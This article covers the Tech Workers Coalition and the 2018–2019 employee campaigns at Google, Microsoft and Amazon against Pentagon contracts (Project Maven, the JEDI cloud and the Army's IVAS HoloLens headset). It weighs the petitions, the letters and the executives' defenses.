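# The Tech Workers Coalition and worker opposition to Pentagon cloud and battlefield technology contracts

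## The Tech Workers Coalition and its 2018 petition against Pentagon contracts

The Tech Workers Coalition (TWC) is an all-volunteer labor network that brings tech engineers together with lower-paid workers in the industry, such as cafeteria staff and security guards on company campuses. In 2018 and 2019 it campaigned alongside Google, Microsoft and Amazon employees who objected to their companies' work for the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon). The objections began at Google, over software for analyzing drone footage, and spread to two other contracts. The Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) was a planned ten-year cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) was an Army program for a soldier's headset, which Microsoft was adapting from its HoloLens. Employees wrote and signed letters inside their companies, while TWC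 petitioned from outside, publicized the letters and gave workers at different firms somewhere to meet.

### Origins and structure

Rachel Melendes and Matt Schaefer founded TWC in 2014. Melendes had worked as a contractor in a tech firm's cafeteria and later became a professional organizer with Unite Here, a service workers' union. Schaefer was a software engineer. *The Beginnings of TWC (excerpt from Against Tech Oligarchy)* (Tan and Redwine, 2026) reports that the pair settled on two principles. They defined a "tech worker" as anyone whose labor keeps the industry running, including content moderators and gig workers. They also insisted that well-paid engineers are workers, whose interests conflict with management's. The second idea was more unusual at the time. *The Making of the Tech Worker Movement* (Tarnoff) points out that employees of firms like Google had traditionally seen themselves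 as professionals, creatives or entrepreneurs.

Volunteers run the Tech Workers Coalition without the hierarchy of most unions. In late 2017 about 500 people used its workspace on Slack, a group messaging service, and small chapters met in cities including Boston, New York and Seattle. By Labor Day 2018 it had five chapters on the West Coast alone. Tan and Redwine say that thousands of people eventually used the Slack workspace. These figures are a rough guide to the group's strength, because membership "consists of attending meetings", according to the coalition's *Worker power in the tech industry*.

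The Tech Workers Coalition (TWC) tells visitors looking for a union that "we are not a union ourselves", though it offers to help them unionize. It represents no workforce in negotiations, so no company has a duty to bargain with it.

In its first years the group mostly supported service workers. Donald Trump's election in November 2016 brought in many more engineers and other office staff. That December, tech executives who had denounced Trump during the campaign met him at Trump Tower. According to Tarnoff, the meeting disillusioned employees who had believed their leaders. TWC's meetings grew, and newcomers could help with union campaigns right away. The group had just begun helping a service workers' union organize security guards in Silicon Valley, and in early 2017 it joined Unite Here's campaign among cafeteria workers at Facebook. TWC members who worked as engineers at Facebook got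 union organizers guest passes to the campus and asked pointed questions at company meetings. The roughly 500 cafeteria workers won their union that July.

TWC also began to appeal to engineers about the products their own companies built. On January 18, 2017, about seventy people, including employees of Facebook, Google and Intel, protested outside the headquarters of Palantir, a data analytics company whose software helped immigration authorities carry out raids and deportations. They aimed the protest at Palantir's staff. Sophie Xie, a former Facebook product designer who took part, called employees "one of the most powerful levers" for change inside a company.

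### Project Maven

Google employees used that leverage a year later, over Project Maven. The Pentagon had set up the program in April 2017 to pick out vehicles and other objects in drone video with machine learning, because its analysts could not keep up with the footage. Google signed a contract that September. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron, 2018) broke the story in March 2018. In it, a Google spokesperson said that the company was supplying programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its open-source machine learning software, and that the technology was "for non-offensive uses only". However, *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) noted that some drones rely on this kind of image analysis to identify people as missile targets. By early April more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking Google's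 chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors "will ever build warfare technology". The count eventually approached 5,000, and dozens of people resigned, according to *Tech Workers Versus the Pentagon* (Tarnoff, 2018). On June 1 Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. Six days later Google published its AI Principles, which included a pledge not to build AI for weapons (the company dropped the pledge in February 2025).

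### JEDI

By then the Pentagon was preparing a far bigger purchase from the same group of companies. A cloud provider keeps servers, storage and software on its own premises and lets customers use them over a network. By mid-2018 the Pentagon already had more than 500 separate clouds, and its officials complained that this kept the military services from sharing data. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Defense's JEDI Cloud Program*, JEDI was to be the general-purpose cloud for most of the department's systems. The winner would supply basic computing and storage, and tools for building applications on them. The $10 billion was a ceiling, and the Pentagon guaranteed only $1 million in orders and an initial two-year term, with options to extend to ten years.

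The Pentagon planned to award the whole JEDI contract to one company. Robert Daigle, a Pentagon official responsible for cost analysis, told reporters in April 2018 that using several clouds would cost more, need more security and slow soldiers down with bureaucracy. The contracting officer later said that multiple contracts would cost about $500 million more, and that connections between clouds would create security risks and make it harder to pool data. Rival vendors and some members of Congress, concerned about competition, replied that a single award could tie the department to one supplier for a decade. Opponents of military work had a different reason to care about the single award, because the winner would run a large share of the department's computing, whatever the department used it for. Kate Conger, the reporter who had broken the Maven story, said in WNYC Studios' *Google Enlists*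 that JEDI would cover "things like email" and also AI.

The cloud was to hold Unclassified, Secret and Top Secret data. New contracting documents in May 2018 showed that it would also hold nuclear weapon design information, according to a Nextgov report that SecureWorld quoted. Atherton (2018) objected in *Pentagon wants nuclear secrets out of the silos and into the cloud* that the best protection for such secrets is to keep them offline.

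Pentagon officials presented JEDI to bidders primarily as a military program. AFCEA's *DOD Pursues Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure* quotes Jay Gibson, the department's chief management officer, telling an industry day in Arlington, Virginia, in March 2018 that the program was "truly about increasing the lethality of our department". The next month, in the Department of Defense's *Cloud Data to Give Warfighters Edge to 'Dominate' in Battlefield*, Gibson again tied it to lethality, which was Defense Secretary James Mattis's first priority. The officials had speed in mind. Daigle said that whoever processes information faster has the advantage in battle, so Gibson's remarks do not show that JEDI would aim or fire weapons. But they made it hard for a bidder to tell its own staff that the contract was for ordinary office computing, or to defend the work as "non-offensive", as Google had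 done with Maven.

### The April 2018 petition

TWC launched its petition, *Tech should not be in the business of war*, in April 2018 on Coworker.org, a site for workplace campaigns, after the Google letter had become public. TWC addressed it to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM, the four companies that Gizmodo's *Tech Workers Ask Google, Microsoft, IBM, and Amazon to Not Pursue Pentagon Contracts* named as expected bidders for JEDI.

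The petitioners asked Google to break its contract with the Pentagon, and asked the other three companies to "stay out of the business of war". They also called on fellow tech workers to adopt binding ethical standards for AI. They did not mention JEDI by name, but they wrote about Maven and "similar contracts" at the other companies, and in a footnote they cited a news story about Google's quiet pursuit of the Pentagon's cloud contract. Press coverage explicitly linked the petition to JEDI, and Conger described the petition on WNYC as a request not to compete for JEDI.

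They first argued that firms holding "vast quantities of sensitive data from users across the globe" should not build "offensive technology for one country's military", because doing so breaks those users' trust. This is a reason to treat Google differently from a traditional arms maker, whose customers are governments and whose staff know what they are building. Eaves (2018) drew the same contrast in *Tech workers revolt*, writing that people who joined Raytheon expected to make war machines, while the line between civilian and military technology had blurred for everyone else.

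The scope of the argument is less clear. The petitioners did not define "offensive", a term that fits a targeting tool much better than a cloud that also carries email. When Google claimed that Maven was non-offensive, they answered that even "benignly-designed tech" had repeatedly led to outcomes nobody intended. That is a reason to distrust a company's assurances about use, but it does not by itself support TWC's later call, in June, for "no more future military contracts". That demand depends on the broader premise that tech companies should have no part in war.

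Second, the petitioners argued that many of them made ethical decisions in their daily design work and could not ignore their moral responsibility for the results. They promised never to "just follow orders" and to hold one another and the industry accountable. They had in mind standards that would bind tech workers as a profession, across employers, but TWC offered no draft and named no body to enforce them.

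Google's AI Principles were the closest thing to a reply to the petition. TWC had asked companies to refuse the Pentagon as a customer, but Google agreed only to refuse certain uses, including weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people. In the same document, it promised to keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. A general-purpose cloud is hard to judge by its principal purpose, and Google cited a possible conflict with its principles, among other reasons, when it withdrew from the JEDI competition that October. The principles applied only to Google, and its management had written them and could change them.

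The petition drew few signatures. It reached ten on the evening of April 19 and a hundred the following afternoon, then slowed. Eaves found 199 on April 30, one short of the goal at the time. The petition had 332 when TWC closed it on June 1, the day of Greene's announcement. That was less than a tenth of the Google letter's total, which The Christian Science Monitor's *In tech worker dissent, signs of a broader shift* put at more than 4,000. The totals are not fully comparable, because only Google's workers signed the letter, while TWC invited "all supporters". The petition page showed no workplaces, so nobody outside TWC could tell how many signers worked in tech. TWC told signers that it might contact them "on the basis of your workplace", which made the petition a way to find new organizers as well as a public statement.

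Amazon and Microsoft did not answer Gizmodo's questions about whether they would bid for JEDI. Google and IBM declined to comment, though IBM had already said publicly that it wanted the contract.

TWC marked the petition "successful" on June 1 and told signers that tech employees "claim this as our victory", but added that it was "just step one". The sequence of events suggests that the petition played a small part in the outcome at most. More than 3,000 Google employees had signed their own letter before TWC's petition went up, and TWC's newsletter that day credited "months of employee-led opposition". Google also let the contract run to its end instead of breaking it. Amazon, Microsoft and IBM had made no commitment when the petition closed.

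### Outside and inside the companies

TWC could petition, demonstrate, publicize and teach from outside the companies. Its weekly newsletter reported each new employee letter to people at other firms. Many chapters ran training sessions with the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, for tech workers with almost no organizing experience. TWC's Slack workspace mattered most at companies that gave staff few places to talk. Tan, who was then organizing at Microsoft, found the company so compartmentalized that he first met many like-minded colleagues on TWC's Slack. He then recruited them into the existing organizing committee.

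Employees could put pressure on Google in ways that outside groups could not. They learned of the Maven contract through internal channels, researched it, questioned executives about it at company meetings and spread memes against it on internal forums. They could also leave. Tarnoff argues that they succeeded because software engineers are expensive to hire and train and can easily find other jobs, so managers fear bad morale, and open discontent puts pressure on them even without a strike. Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts likewise told The Christian Science Monitor that such specialists are "not easily replaceable". Jessa Lingel, a communications scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, was less sure, and suggested to the same newspaper that customers might have more influence by refusing to buy from these companies than programmers would by protesting.

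TWC's role is hard to separate from that of organizers inside the companies, because the same people often belonged to both groups. Tan and Redwine write that many participants in the early campaigns were TWC members and that the group was a "crucial, if subtle, influence" on organizers at several companies. Both are longtime members, and Tan helped organize open letters at Microsoft, according to Collective Action in Tech's *Against Tech Oligarchy*. They are well placed to know who took part, but they also have a stake in the group's importance. Their claim is most credible for Microsoft, where Tan saw the recruiting firsthand. Google's staff had less need of an outside meeting place because they had thousands of internal mailing lists and a company culture that tolerated open argument with management.

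## The JEDI cloud bids at Google, Microsoft and Amazon in October 2018

The Pentagon's deadline for JEDI bids was October 12, 2018, four months after Google told its staff it would let the Maven contract lapse. Google dropped out on October 8. Microsoft and Amazon stayed in, and their leaders publicly defended working for the military before the end of the month.

### Google's withdrawal

Google had pursued the contract quietly. According to Defense One's *Google is Pursuing the Pentagon’s Giant Cloud Contract Quietly* (2018), Google co-founder Sergey Brin and Sundar Pichai spent half a day with Defense Secretary James Mattis in August 2017, describing the company's move to cloud computing and its work on AI. Mattis also met Amazon representatives on the trip. He had left Washington with deep reservations about a department-wide cloud and came back convinced. By April 2018, a senior defense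 official expected a three-way race between Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Amazon and Microsoft had appeared at public events about JEDI, but Google kept its interest out of the press and, employees said, hid it from its own workers. Several employees were surprised to learn that the company might bid, and expected many colleagues to object to supporting combat operations, even indirectly.

Aileen Black, who led Google's US government business, broke the news of the withdrawal in an interview with Federal News Network (2018). A company spokesperson said Google withdrew because it "couldn't be assured" that JEDI would align with its AI Principles and because parts of the contract required government certifications that Google did not hold. The spokesperson also said that if the Pentagon had opened the contract to several suppliers, Google would have offered "a compelling solution for portions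 of it", as Jonnalagadda reported in *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract*.

TWC rejected this account. CircleID's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon’s $10B Cloud Competition* reproduced a tweet in which TWC said that Google had "every intention of bidding" and that its executives had spent hours courting military officials. "They only dropped out due to sustained employee pressure," the tweet said. The South China Morning Post's *Google drops out of Pentagon’s US$10 billion cloud competition* quoted a TWC statement that tech workers "have significant power, and are increasingly willing to use it".

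The first half of TWC's claim fits Defense One's reporting well. The word "only" is harder to defend, because Google also faced practical obstacles. In March 2018 it received provisional approval to handle government data at the "moderate" security level, while Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearances, according to Gadgets 360. This gap alone did not rule Google out, because the Pentagon's draft requirements would have given the winner nine months to qualify for secret and top-secret data, and Amazon had built its own capability only after winning important contracts.

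Google's employees had also contributed to the company's certification problem. Early in 2018 nine engineers in the cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a feature that physically separates one customer's computers from the others on a network. Agencies that handle sensitive data often want it. BNN Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) reports that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, responded by postponing the feature, though another person familiar with the dispute said that the engineers had only reduced its scope. Bloomberg's reporters wrote in June that Google might struggle to win portions of JEDI without the feature, but also that it was not very difficult to build and that Google could easily have assigned other engineers to it. Even without the boycott, Google might not have been ready by October.

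The Pentagon's plan to award the contract to a single company was a second obstacle. Officials and vendors widely considered Amazon the front-runner, and Futurism's *JEDI Mind Tricks* suggested that Google left because it knew it could not win. If so, Google lost little by giving an ethical reason for abandoning a weak bid. According to Edwards (2018), Black also said that Google was "heavily pursuing" Pentagon contracts that allowed several clouds, which is consistent with this explanation.

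Google's reasons are compatible, though. If the Pentagon had chosen several suppliers, Google could have taken only the work that it was certified for and that fit its principles, whereas a sole supplier would have had to take everything, including support for combat. The principles evidently never ruled out a Pentagon cloud as such. When Google pursued JEDI's multi-supplier successor in 2021, its cloud chief, Thomas Kurian, told staff that there were many areas where the company could contribute "with no conflict to Google's AI principles", according to TechRadar's *Google's military cloud deal is still ruffling feathers internally*.

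Detrick (2018), in *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*, found it unclear why Google decided not to bid four days before the deadline. Google had held its certification level since March, and the Pentagon had issued the final requirements in July, after Microsoft, IBM and Oracle had lobbied for months against a single winner. Detrick also reported that some observers questioned how principles that ruled out JEDI could permit Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was developing for China.

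Employee pressure probably influenced Google's decision mainly through the Maven protest. Google wrote its AI Principles in response to that protest, so even by the company's own account, its first reason for leaving JEDI traces back to the employees. The protest also hurt Google's standing at the Pentagon, where the senior official called its internal division "baggage" that made it a less attractive partner. Most likely, the employees made it harder for Google to pursue a bid it was already unlikely to win. Nolan (2026) goes further and writes that the backlash made Google wary of any project to help the US defense industry. Black's remarks suggest a narrower retreat, at least in October 2018.

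### The Microsoft letter

Microsoft was openly competing. In the week of the deadline, Julia White, a corporate vice president for its Azure cloud service, published a blog post citing the company's forty-year relationship with the Department of Defense. On Friday, October 12, a group signing as "employees of Microsoft" replied with an open letter on Medium that ended with "Microsoft, don't bid on JEDI."

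The employees quoted Jay Gibson's remark about lethality and wrote that many of them did not believe their work "should be used for waging war". They said they had joined the company hoping to empower people. Their more distinctive complaint, according to CRN's *Employees To Microsoft*, was that the contract was so large and secretive that it was "nearly impossible to know what we as workers would be building". An engineer who accepts some military uses and rejects others could share this complaint, because they would still need to know which uses the contract covers.

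The employees then argued that, under the AI ethics guidelines Microsoft had published in the book *The Future Computed*, an internal AI ethics committee should review JEDI. But they had little faith in the committee. The Hill's *Microsoft employees urge company not to pursue $10 billion Pentagon contract* quotes them calling it "an opaque ethics body that arbitrates moral decisions". Gizmodo's *Employees Protest Microsoft Bid for Huge Military Contract* reports that they asked how the people who build these services will know whether their work aids "profiling, surveillance, or killing", and called for clear guidelines, accountability and transparency.

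The letter also addressed the most common practical objection, that a rival would do the work if Microsoft refused. The employees said they would ask that rival's workers to refuse as well, and added, "A race to the bottom is not an ethical position." Their moral argument is that another company's willingness to do something wrong is no excuse for doing it. This is sound, but it assumes that the work is wrong, which is the point in dispute. Their strategic argument is that a refusal that spread from company to company would eventually leave the Pentagon without a capable supplier. Google's exit that week gave the employees some encouragement, but Amazon, IBM and Oracle were still competing for the contract.

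Microsoft said that it could not verify the letter's authenticity, and Computer Weekly's *Microsoft staff allegedly pen open letter urging firm to drop bid* treated the authorship as an allegation. Medium confirmed to The Hill that Microsoft employees had written it. In an article carried by MacSurfer, Siobhan O'Connor, Medium's vice president of editorial, explained that someone the editors knew had brought them the letter and that Medium had then verified the authors' employment. This is good evidence that the letter was genuine, but we don't know how many people supported it, because it referred to "many Microsoft employees" without giving names or a count. Google's letter against Maven, by contrast, had thousands of signatures.

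The letter came too late to prevent a bid. Microsoft submitted its offer on October 12, and Gizmodo, citing the trade publication FedScoop, reported that the letter appeared hours after bids were due. The employees could then only hope that Microsoft would withdraw, and the company gave no sign of considering it. Medium's paywall somewhat limited the letter's reach, although O'Connor said it was widely read.

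### The Amazon letter

The letter that Amazon employees had signed was about different customers. They addressed it to Jeff Bezos, the chief executive, in June 2018, and Gizmodo printed the full text. They made three demands:

- that Amazon stop selling its face recognition software, Rekognition, to law enforcement;
- that it stop providing infrastructure to Palantir and other partners that help US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE);
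- that it adopt transparency and accountability measures, including an account of which law enforcement agencies use its services and how.

The Amazon employees did not mention JEDI or the Pentagon, but the reasoning behind their second demand could extend to a military cloud. Gizmodo observed that theirs appeared to be the first employee letter to ask a company to remove a customer from its cloud platform, whereas earlier letters had asked companies to end a specific contract. Leaders at Google and Microsoft had distinguished general cloud services from technology made to cause harm. The Amazon employees rejected that distinction when they wrote, "We refuse to build the platform that powers ICE." Someone who agrees with them has a reason to object to JEDI too, no matter how much of it would be used for email.

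Interest in the June letter revived in October. Bezos defended Pentagon work at a *Wired* magazine conference on October 15, and the next day an anonymous Amazon employee published an op-ed on Medium, which had verified the writer's employment. The op-ed pressed Amazon to answer the letter, which more than 450 employees had by then signed, according to KTVB. Fox News reported in *ACLU calls out Amazon’s facial recognition tool* that the employee, in an accompanying interview, described the company's response so far as "radio silence". The op-ed closed with a choice between selling "dangerous surveillance systems to police" and standing up for what is right.

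The Tech Workers Coalition presented the episode differently in its weekly newsletter. *Issue 22* opened with Bezos's pursuit of JEDI and reported that Amazon workers had "responded with a statement making known their open dissent". It then quoted an employee who said they were following the Google staff who had opposed Maven and the Microsoft staff who were opposing JEDI. The employee added that, "regardless of our views on the military", nobody should profit from "increasing the lethality" of the armed forces. A week later, *Issue 23* described the statement as an "open letter protesting the company's pursuit of the Pentagon project JEDI", before turning to Rekognition and ICE.

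The passage that TWC quoted does concern JEDI. The employee sided with Microsoft's objectors and borrowed Gibson's phrase about the contract. But the employee did not ask Amazon, in those lines, to withdraw its bid, and the demands reported by news outlets were those from June. The documented opposition to JEDI inside Amazon therefore consists of a few sentences by one anonymous person. The 450 signatures were for the campaign over policing and deportation, and many signers may have had no view of the Pentagon's cloud or a favorable one. TWC wanted to join the campaigns at different companies into one movement, and Issue 23 ends by urging workers to organize "across roles, companies, and borders". The newsletter's summary suited that purpose, but a reader who relied on it would have pictured an Amazon revolt over JEDI much like the one at Google over Maven.

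### Bezos's defense

"This is a great country and it does need to be defended," Bezos said on October 15, according to SpaceWar's *Bezos defends Amazon effort for Pentagon cloud project* (2018). He warned that the United States would be "in trouble" if big tech companies turned their backs on the Department of Defense.

The Amazon employee objected to profiting from lethality but did not dispute that the country needs defending. The objection is weak on its own, because any military has to buy its equipment from someone. Bezos's warning is also incomplete. If Amazon alone had withdrawn, Microsoft, IBM and Oracle would have kept competing, so the danger he described would arise only if most of the capable companies refused together, which is what the Microsoft employees were calling for. On this point, Bezos took their strategy more seriously than people who told them a rival would step in.

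In *Amazon's Jeff Bezos Talks Government Contracts and Blue Origin Rockets* (Vanian, 2018), Bezos also says that great leaders "make the right decision even if it's unpopular". This implies that opposition from staff is no reason to stop, however many employees object, but it doesn't show that bidding for JEDI was right. Amazon's employees had argued the opposite in June, when they demanded "a choice in what we build" and a say in its use. They cited IBM, whose systems had helped Hitler's regime, as a company that took no responsibility until it was too late.

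Bezos also conceded that autocrats might misuse technology, but said that societies develop an "immune response" and correct misuse in time. The employee who wrote the op-ed replied, "If Amazon waits, we think the harm will be difficult to undo." The Hill's *Amazon worker pushes Bezos to stop selling facial recognition tech* reports that the employee also criticized Teresa Carlson, who ran Amazon's cloud business for governments. In July Carlson had said Amazon was "unwaveringly committed" to the US government, according to The Intercept (2018), and the employee quoted her as saying that the company did not "know everything they're actually utilizing the tool for". Societies can correct misuse only if somebody notices it, and Carlson's admission makes it doubtful that Amazon would. The employee was writing about police surveillance, but the point applies at least as strongly to a classified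 military system, which the public cannot inspect.

### Brad Smith's defense

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, discussed military work with employees at a company meeting on October 25. The next day, Smith published Microsoft's *Technology and the US military* (2018). It addressed several themes of the October 12 letter but did not mention the letter itself.

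Smith started from the view that the people who defend the United States should have "access to the nation's best technology". He conceded that the military's record was imperfect, but pointed to the Civil War and the Second World War as just wars and to the forces' work after natural disasters. The employees had said that they did not join Microsoft "with the intent of ending lives". Smith's examples are a fair answer to anyone who thinks that all military work is wrong, but they do not help an employee judge this contract. He described JEDI only briefly, and his statement that it would rebuild the department's computing "from the Pentagon to field-level support" of its troops made it harder to regard JEDI as office software.

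He then appealed to civilian control of the military, writing that the executive branch, Congress and the courts govern it and that public laws on weapons have repeatedly proved vital. The employees had already cited oversight by the Trump administration as a reason to distrust the project. Smith's premise is a stronger answer to the idea that a software company should decide how a democracy fights than to employees who only decline to take part. It also doesn't address the complaint about secrecy, because officials can supervise a program closely while the engineers who build it know almost nothing about its uses.

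Smith's third premise was that companies lose influence when they withdraw. He argued that governments could not address autonomous weapons wisely if the people who knew most about the technology left the conversation. Leaving the market would "reduce our opportunity to engage in the public debate". Microsoft could point to its record of challenging governments over surveillance and cyberweapons, but Smith named no use of JEDI that the company would refuse and no condition attached to its bid. Google's AI Principles are some evidence against his premise, because employees had won them by refusing to go along with Maven. Those principles applied only to Google, however, while Smith hoped to shape laws that would bind every company.

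Finally, Smith wrote that Microsoft did not expect everyone to agree with it, and that its human resources staff would help employees move to other projects "for whatever reason". This was a real concession to individual conscience, particularly for employees who were citizens of other countries, but the employees had asked in their letter for Microsoft to change what it sold. The offer was also hard to use, because employees could not tell whether they needed to transfer. They had written that, without more transparency, the average Microsoft worker could not know whether their code was "intended to harm and surveil". Switching teams might not have helped much either. White had told CRN that Microsoft looked forward to providing the Pentagon with "our latest commercial innovations", so an engineer who improved the ordinary Azure service for business customers could also be improving the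 military's cloud.

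## Microsoft employees' 2019 letter against the Army headset contract

On November 28, 2018, about a month after Brad Smith defended military work in his October post, the Army hired Microsoft to adapt its HoloLens headset for combat under the IVAS program. The contract had a much more specific purpose than JEDI. Microsoft employees published a letter against the headset contract the following February.

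### The headset and the contract

HoloLens is an augmented reality headset that lays computer images over the wearer's view of the surroundings. It combines cameras, microphones and light sensors with a holographic display, according to C4ISRNet's *Microsoft workers thumbs down on heads-up displays for war*. The wearer controls it by voice or hand gestures. It can show, for example, repair instructions floating over a broken gadget (Fortune, 2021).

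The Army wanted a single headset with which soldiers could "Fight, Rehearse, and Train". Its procurement documents, quoted by CNN Business (2019), called for night vision, communication, targeting and threat recognition, so that squads would be "first to detect, decide, and engage". Army Undersecretary Ryan McCarthy said in Task & Purpose's *‘We do not want to become war profiteers’* that the headset could record soldiers' marksmanship and heart rates during training, and that the Army could use the data to improve their performance.

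The $479 million contract required Microsoft to supply 2,550 prototypes in four batches over 24 months, according to Auganix's *Microsoft employees call on company to end $479 million IVAS contract* (2019). The Army might eventually buy more than 100,000 headsets, as Bloomberg News' *Microsoft wins US$480M contract to provide U.S. army with augmented reality prototypes* (2018) reported, but it had not committed to that. The US and Israeli militaries had already used HoloLens in training, but its use in live combat would be new.

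### The letter

On Friday, February 22, 2019, a small group of Microsoft employees posted a letter to Smith and to Satya Nadella, the chief executive, on an internal message board. They also tweeted a copy under the name Microsoft Workers 4 Good. BuzzFeed News' *Microsoft Employees Are Demanding The Company Cancel Its HoloLens Contract* printed the full text, which made three demands:

- that Microsoft cancel the IVAS contract;
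- that it stop developing "any and all weapons technologies" and publish an acceptable use policy committing it to this;
- that it appoint an independent, external ethics board with the power to enforce the policy.

The October letter had expressed little faith in AETHER, Microsoft's internal AI ethics committee. The February letter expressed none, calling the committee opaque and arguing that the IVAS contract proved it was not "robust enough to prevent weapons development". That inference is shaky because Microsoft's leaders had openly decided to work with the military, so a committee that let IVAS through may have been following company policy. If so, a stronger committee would change little unless the policy also changed.

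The employees' central claim was that Microsoft had licensed technology to the military before but had "never crossed the line into weapons development" until this contract. Microsoft was certainly doing more than licensing, because the Army was paying it to design prototypes to military requirements. Whether a headset counts as a weapon is harder to say. It fires nothing, and C4ISRNet described the protesters as people involved in making sensors. The employees pointed to its purpose, writing that IVAS "is designed to help people kill". The Army's own documents give them good support, because "increased lethality" was part of the contract's stated objective and targeting was one of the functions the Army asked for. Opponents of JEDI had to rely on an official's remark about lethality.

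The employees also argued that IVAS would turn warfare into a "video game" and distance soldiers from bloodshed. This is the weakest part of the letter because they offered no evidence for it, and a soldier wearing the headset is still on the battlefield and can still see it. Mobbs, a veteran of Afghanistan, replied in *Dear Microsoft workers protesting the Army* that the employees were describing their own distance from war, which came from living behind a computer screen. His reply criticizes the employees more than it addresses the headset. *Microsoft's Moral Abdication*, a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, offers a better reply, although it otherwise sides with the employees. It concedes that IVAS might help soldiers tell combatants from civilians and so reduce unnecessary suffering.

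In October, Smith had offered to help objectors move to other projects. The employees answered that this "ignores the problem that workers are not properly informed" about the use of their work. That complaint is less convincing for people assigned to IVAS than it was for JEDI, since the Army had published what the headset was for. It is much stronger for the engineers who had built HoloLens before the contract existed. According to the letter, they had believed it would help architects design buildings and help people learn surgery or the piano. Transferring these engineers could spare them future work on IVAS, but the Army headset would still use what they had already contributed.

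Still, engineers can hardly expect a veto over every later use of a general-purpose device that their employer owns. The use policy in the second demand is a more practical remedy. With it, engineers would know what Microsoft was prepared to do with a product before they spent years on it. Even a policy that permitted weapons would help, because engineers who objected could avoid the project from the start.

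### How many employees agreed

More than fifty employees had signed the letter when BuzzFeed News published it, and O'Brien (2019) gave the same figure in the Associated Press story *Microsoft workers protest use of HoloLens headsets for war*. The later counts all came from the organizers, who claimed more than 100 signatures within the first day, according to Common Dreams (2019), and then more than 150, according to MacSurfer's *Microsoft workers protest*. By the following Tuesday, February 26, they were claiming over 250 on Twitter, as Task & Purpose reported.

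The letter's 250 signers were about one in 500 of Microsoft's more than 130,000 employees. The Google employees' letter against Maven had drawn more than 3,000 signers. The Microsoft count doesn't show a broad revolt, though it is only a minimum for the number of objectors, since it covers a few days and some may have been unwilling to sign an attack on their employer's product.

A survey from the following year gives a rough idea of what people who did not sign such letters thought. For *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (2020), Aiken, Kagan and Page of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at US companies between March and May 2020. Of the 160 who responded, 38 percent felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the Pentagon, nearly 40 percent were neutral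 and less than a quarter felt negative, including 7 percent who felt extremely negative.

Opinions varied with the project, though. The researchers asked each respondent whether they would work on one of five imaginary Pentagon contracts. Two closely resembled IVAS because they used machine learning and augmented reality headsets to make soldiers more effective in battle. Of the 19 people shown the version meant to assist US combat efforts, eight (42 percent) were willing to work on it. Of the 21 shown a contract for US disaster relief, 86 percent were willing.

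Respondents who saw a battlefield contract most often said they would avoid working on the project. Very few in the survey would have resigned or protested publicly. If Microsoft's staff were similar, the signers were unusual mainly in speaking up, and many colleagues who shared their reluctance would have been content with the transfer Smith offered. The survey is weak evidence for this, however, because one person more or less would move the 42 percent by about five points, and 96 percent of the people contacted never responded. The researchers warn that those people may have held different views.

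A larger survey by RAND, a research organization, had similar results. RAND surveyed 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021. ExecutiveGov (2022) reported that at least a third of those at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI.

Aiken and colleagues also found some support for the complaint that workers are poorly informed. Only 17 percent of respondents always knew who was funding their projects, and fewer than a third knew more than half of the time. Workers who do not know that their project is military cannot ask to be transferred off it.

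### The Tech Workers Coalition's newsletter

Microsoft employees wrote the letter, and TWC described it as theirs. Some of the employees who wrote it may also have belonged to TWC, as Tan did when he was organizing at Microsoft, but TWC's documented role was publicity. It led issue 37 of its newsletter, *Microsoft workers challenge "lethal" Hololens*, with the demand to end the contract.

Most of the item dealt with timing. Microsoft was to unveil HoloLens 2 in Barcelona on Sunday, February 24, at the Mobile World Congress, a large trade show. The newsletter quoted the online magazine *Slate*, which argued that publishing the letter just before the launch was riskier for the employees but "potentially more painful for their bosses". The headset might come to seem toxic to customers and to engineers Microsoft hoped to recruit. *Slate* thought that losing talent would hurt the company far more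 than losing sales. TWC concluded that because companies depend on "the effort and talent of their workers", threatening to withhold these is a key tool for changing the industry, and it gave Project Maven as its example of success.

The timing helped the letter get a public response. Three days after it appeared, CNN interviewed Nadella at the trade show and he had to defend the contract, although the organizers were then claiming only about a hundred signatures. By contrast, Smith's October post had not mentioned the JEDI letter.

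The threat to withhold talent was much less developed. The employees wrote that they "refuse to create technology for warfare", but they set no deadline and named no consequence if Microsoft kept the contract. The Army cared about recruitment, and McCarthy told reporters that week that he hoped "our best and brightest" would want to make systems for the military. The organizers would have needed many more engineers, or a few whom the project could not replace, to turn that concern into pressure.

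### Nadella's defense

Microsoft said on the day of the letter that it remained committed to supplying the Department of Defense, including the Army "under this contract", according to The Washington Times (2019). On February 25, Nadella told CNN Business that Microsoft had made a "principled decision" not to "withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies", because those institutions protect people's freedoms. He said the issue was being a responsible corporate citizen in a democracy, not the views of 50 or 100 employees "or even 100,000 people in a company".

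Nadella's best argument is in his remark about 100,000 people. Microsoft's staff, unlike the officials who decide how to equip the Army, were not chosen by voters. If the few companies able to build a technology all refused to supply it, their employees or executives would in effect be overruling an elected government. The small number of signatures doesn't affect this argument, which would hold even if every employee had signed.

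But an elected government's right to buy a headset does not oblige any particular company to make one. When Google declined to renew its Maven contract, it overruled no one, and the Pentagon was free to find another supplier. Taken literally, Nadella's principle would also require Microsoft to supply any weapon a democracy asked for, which is more than most supporters of military work would accept.

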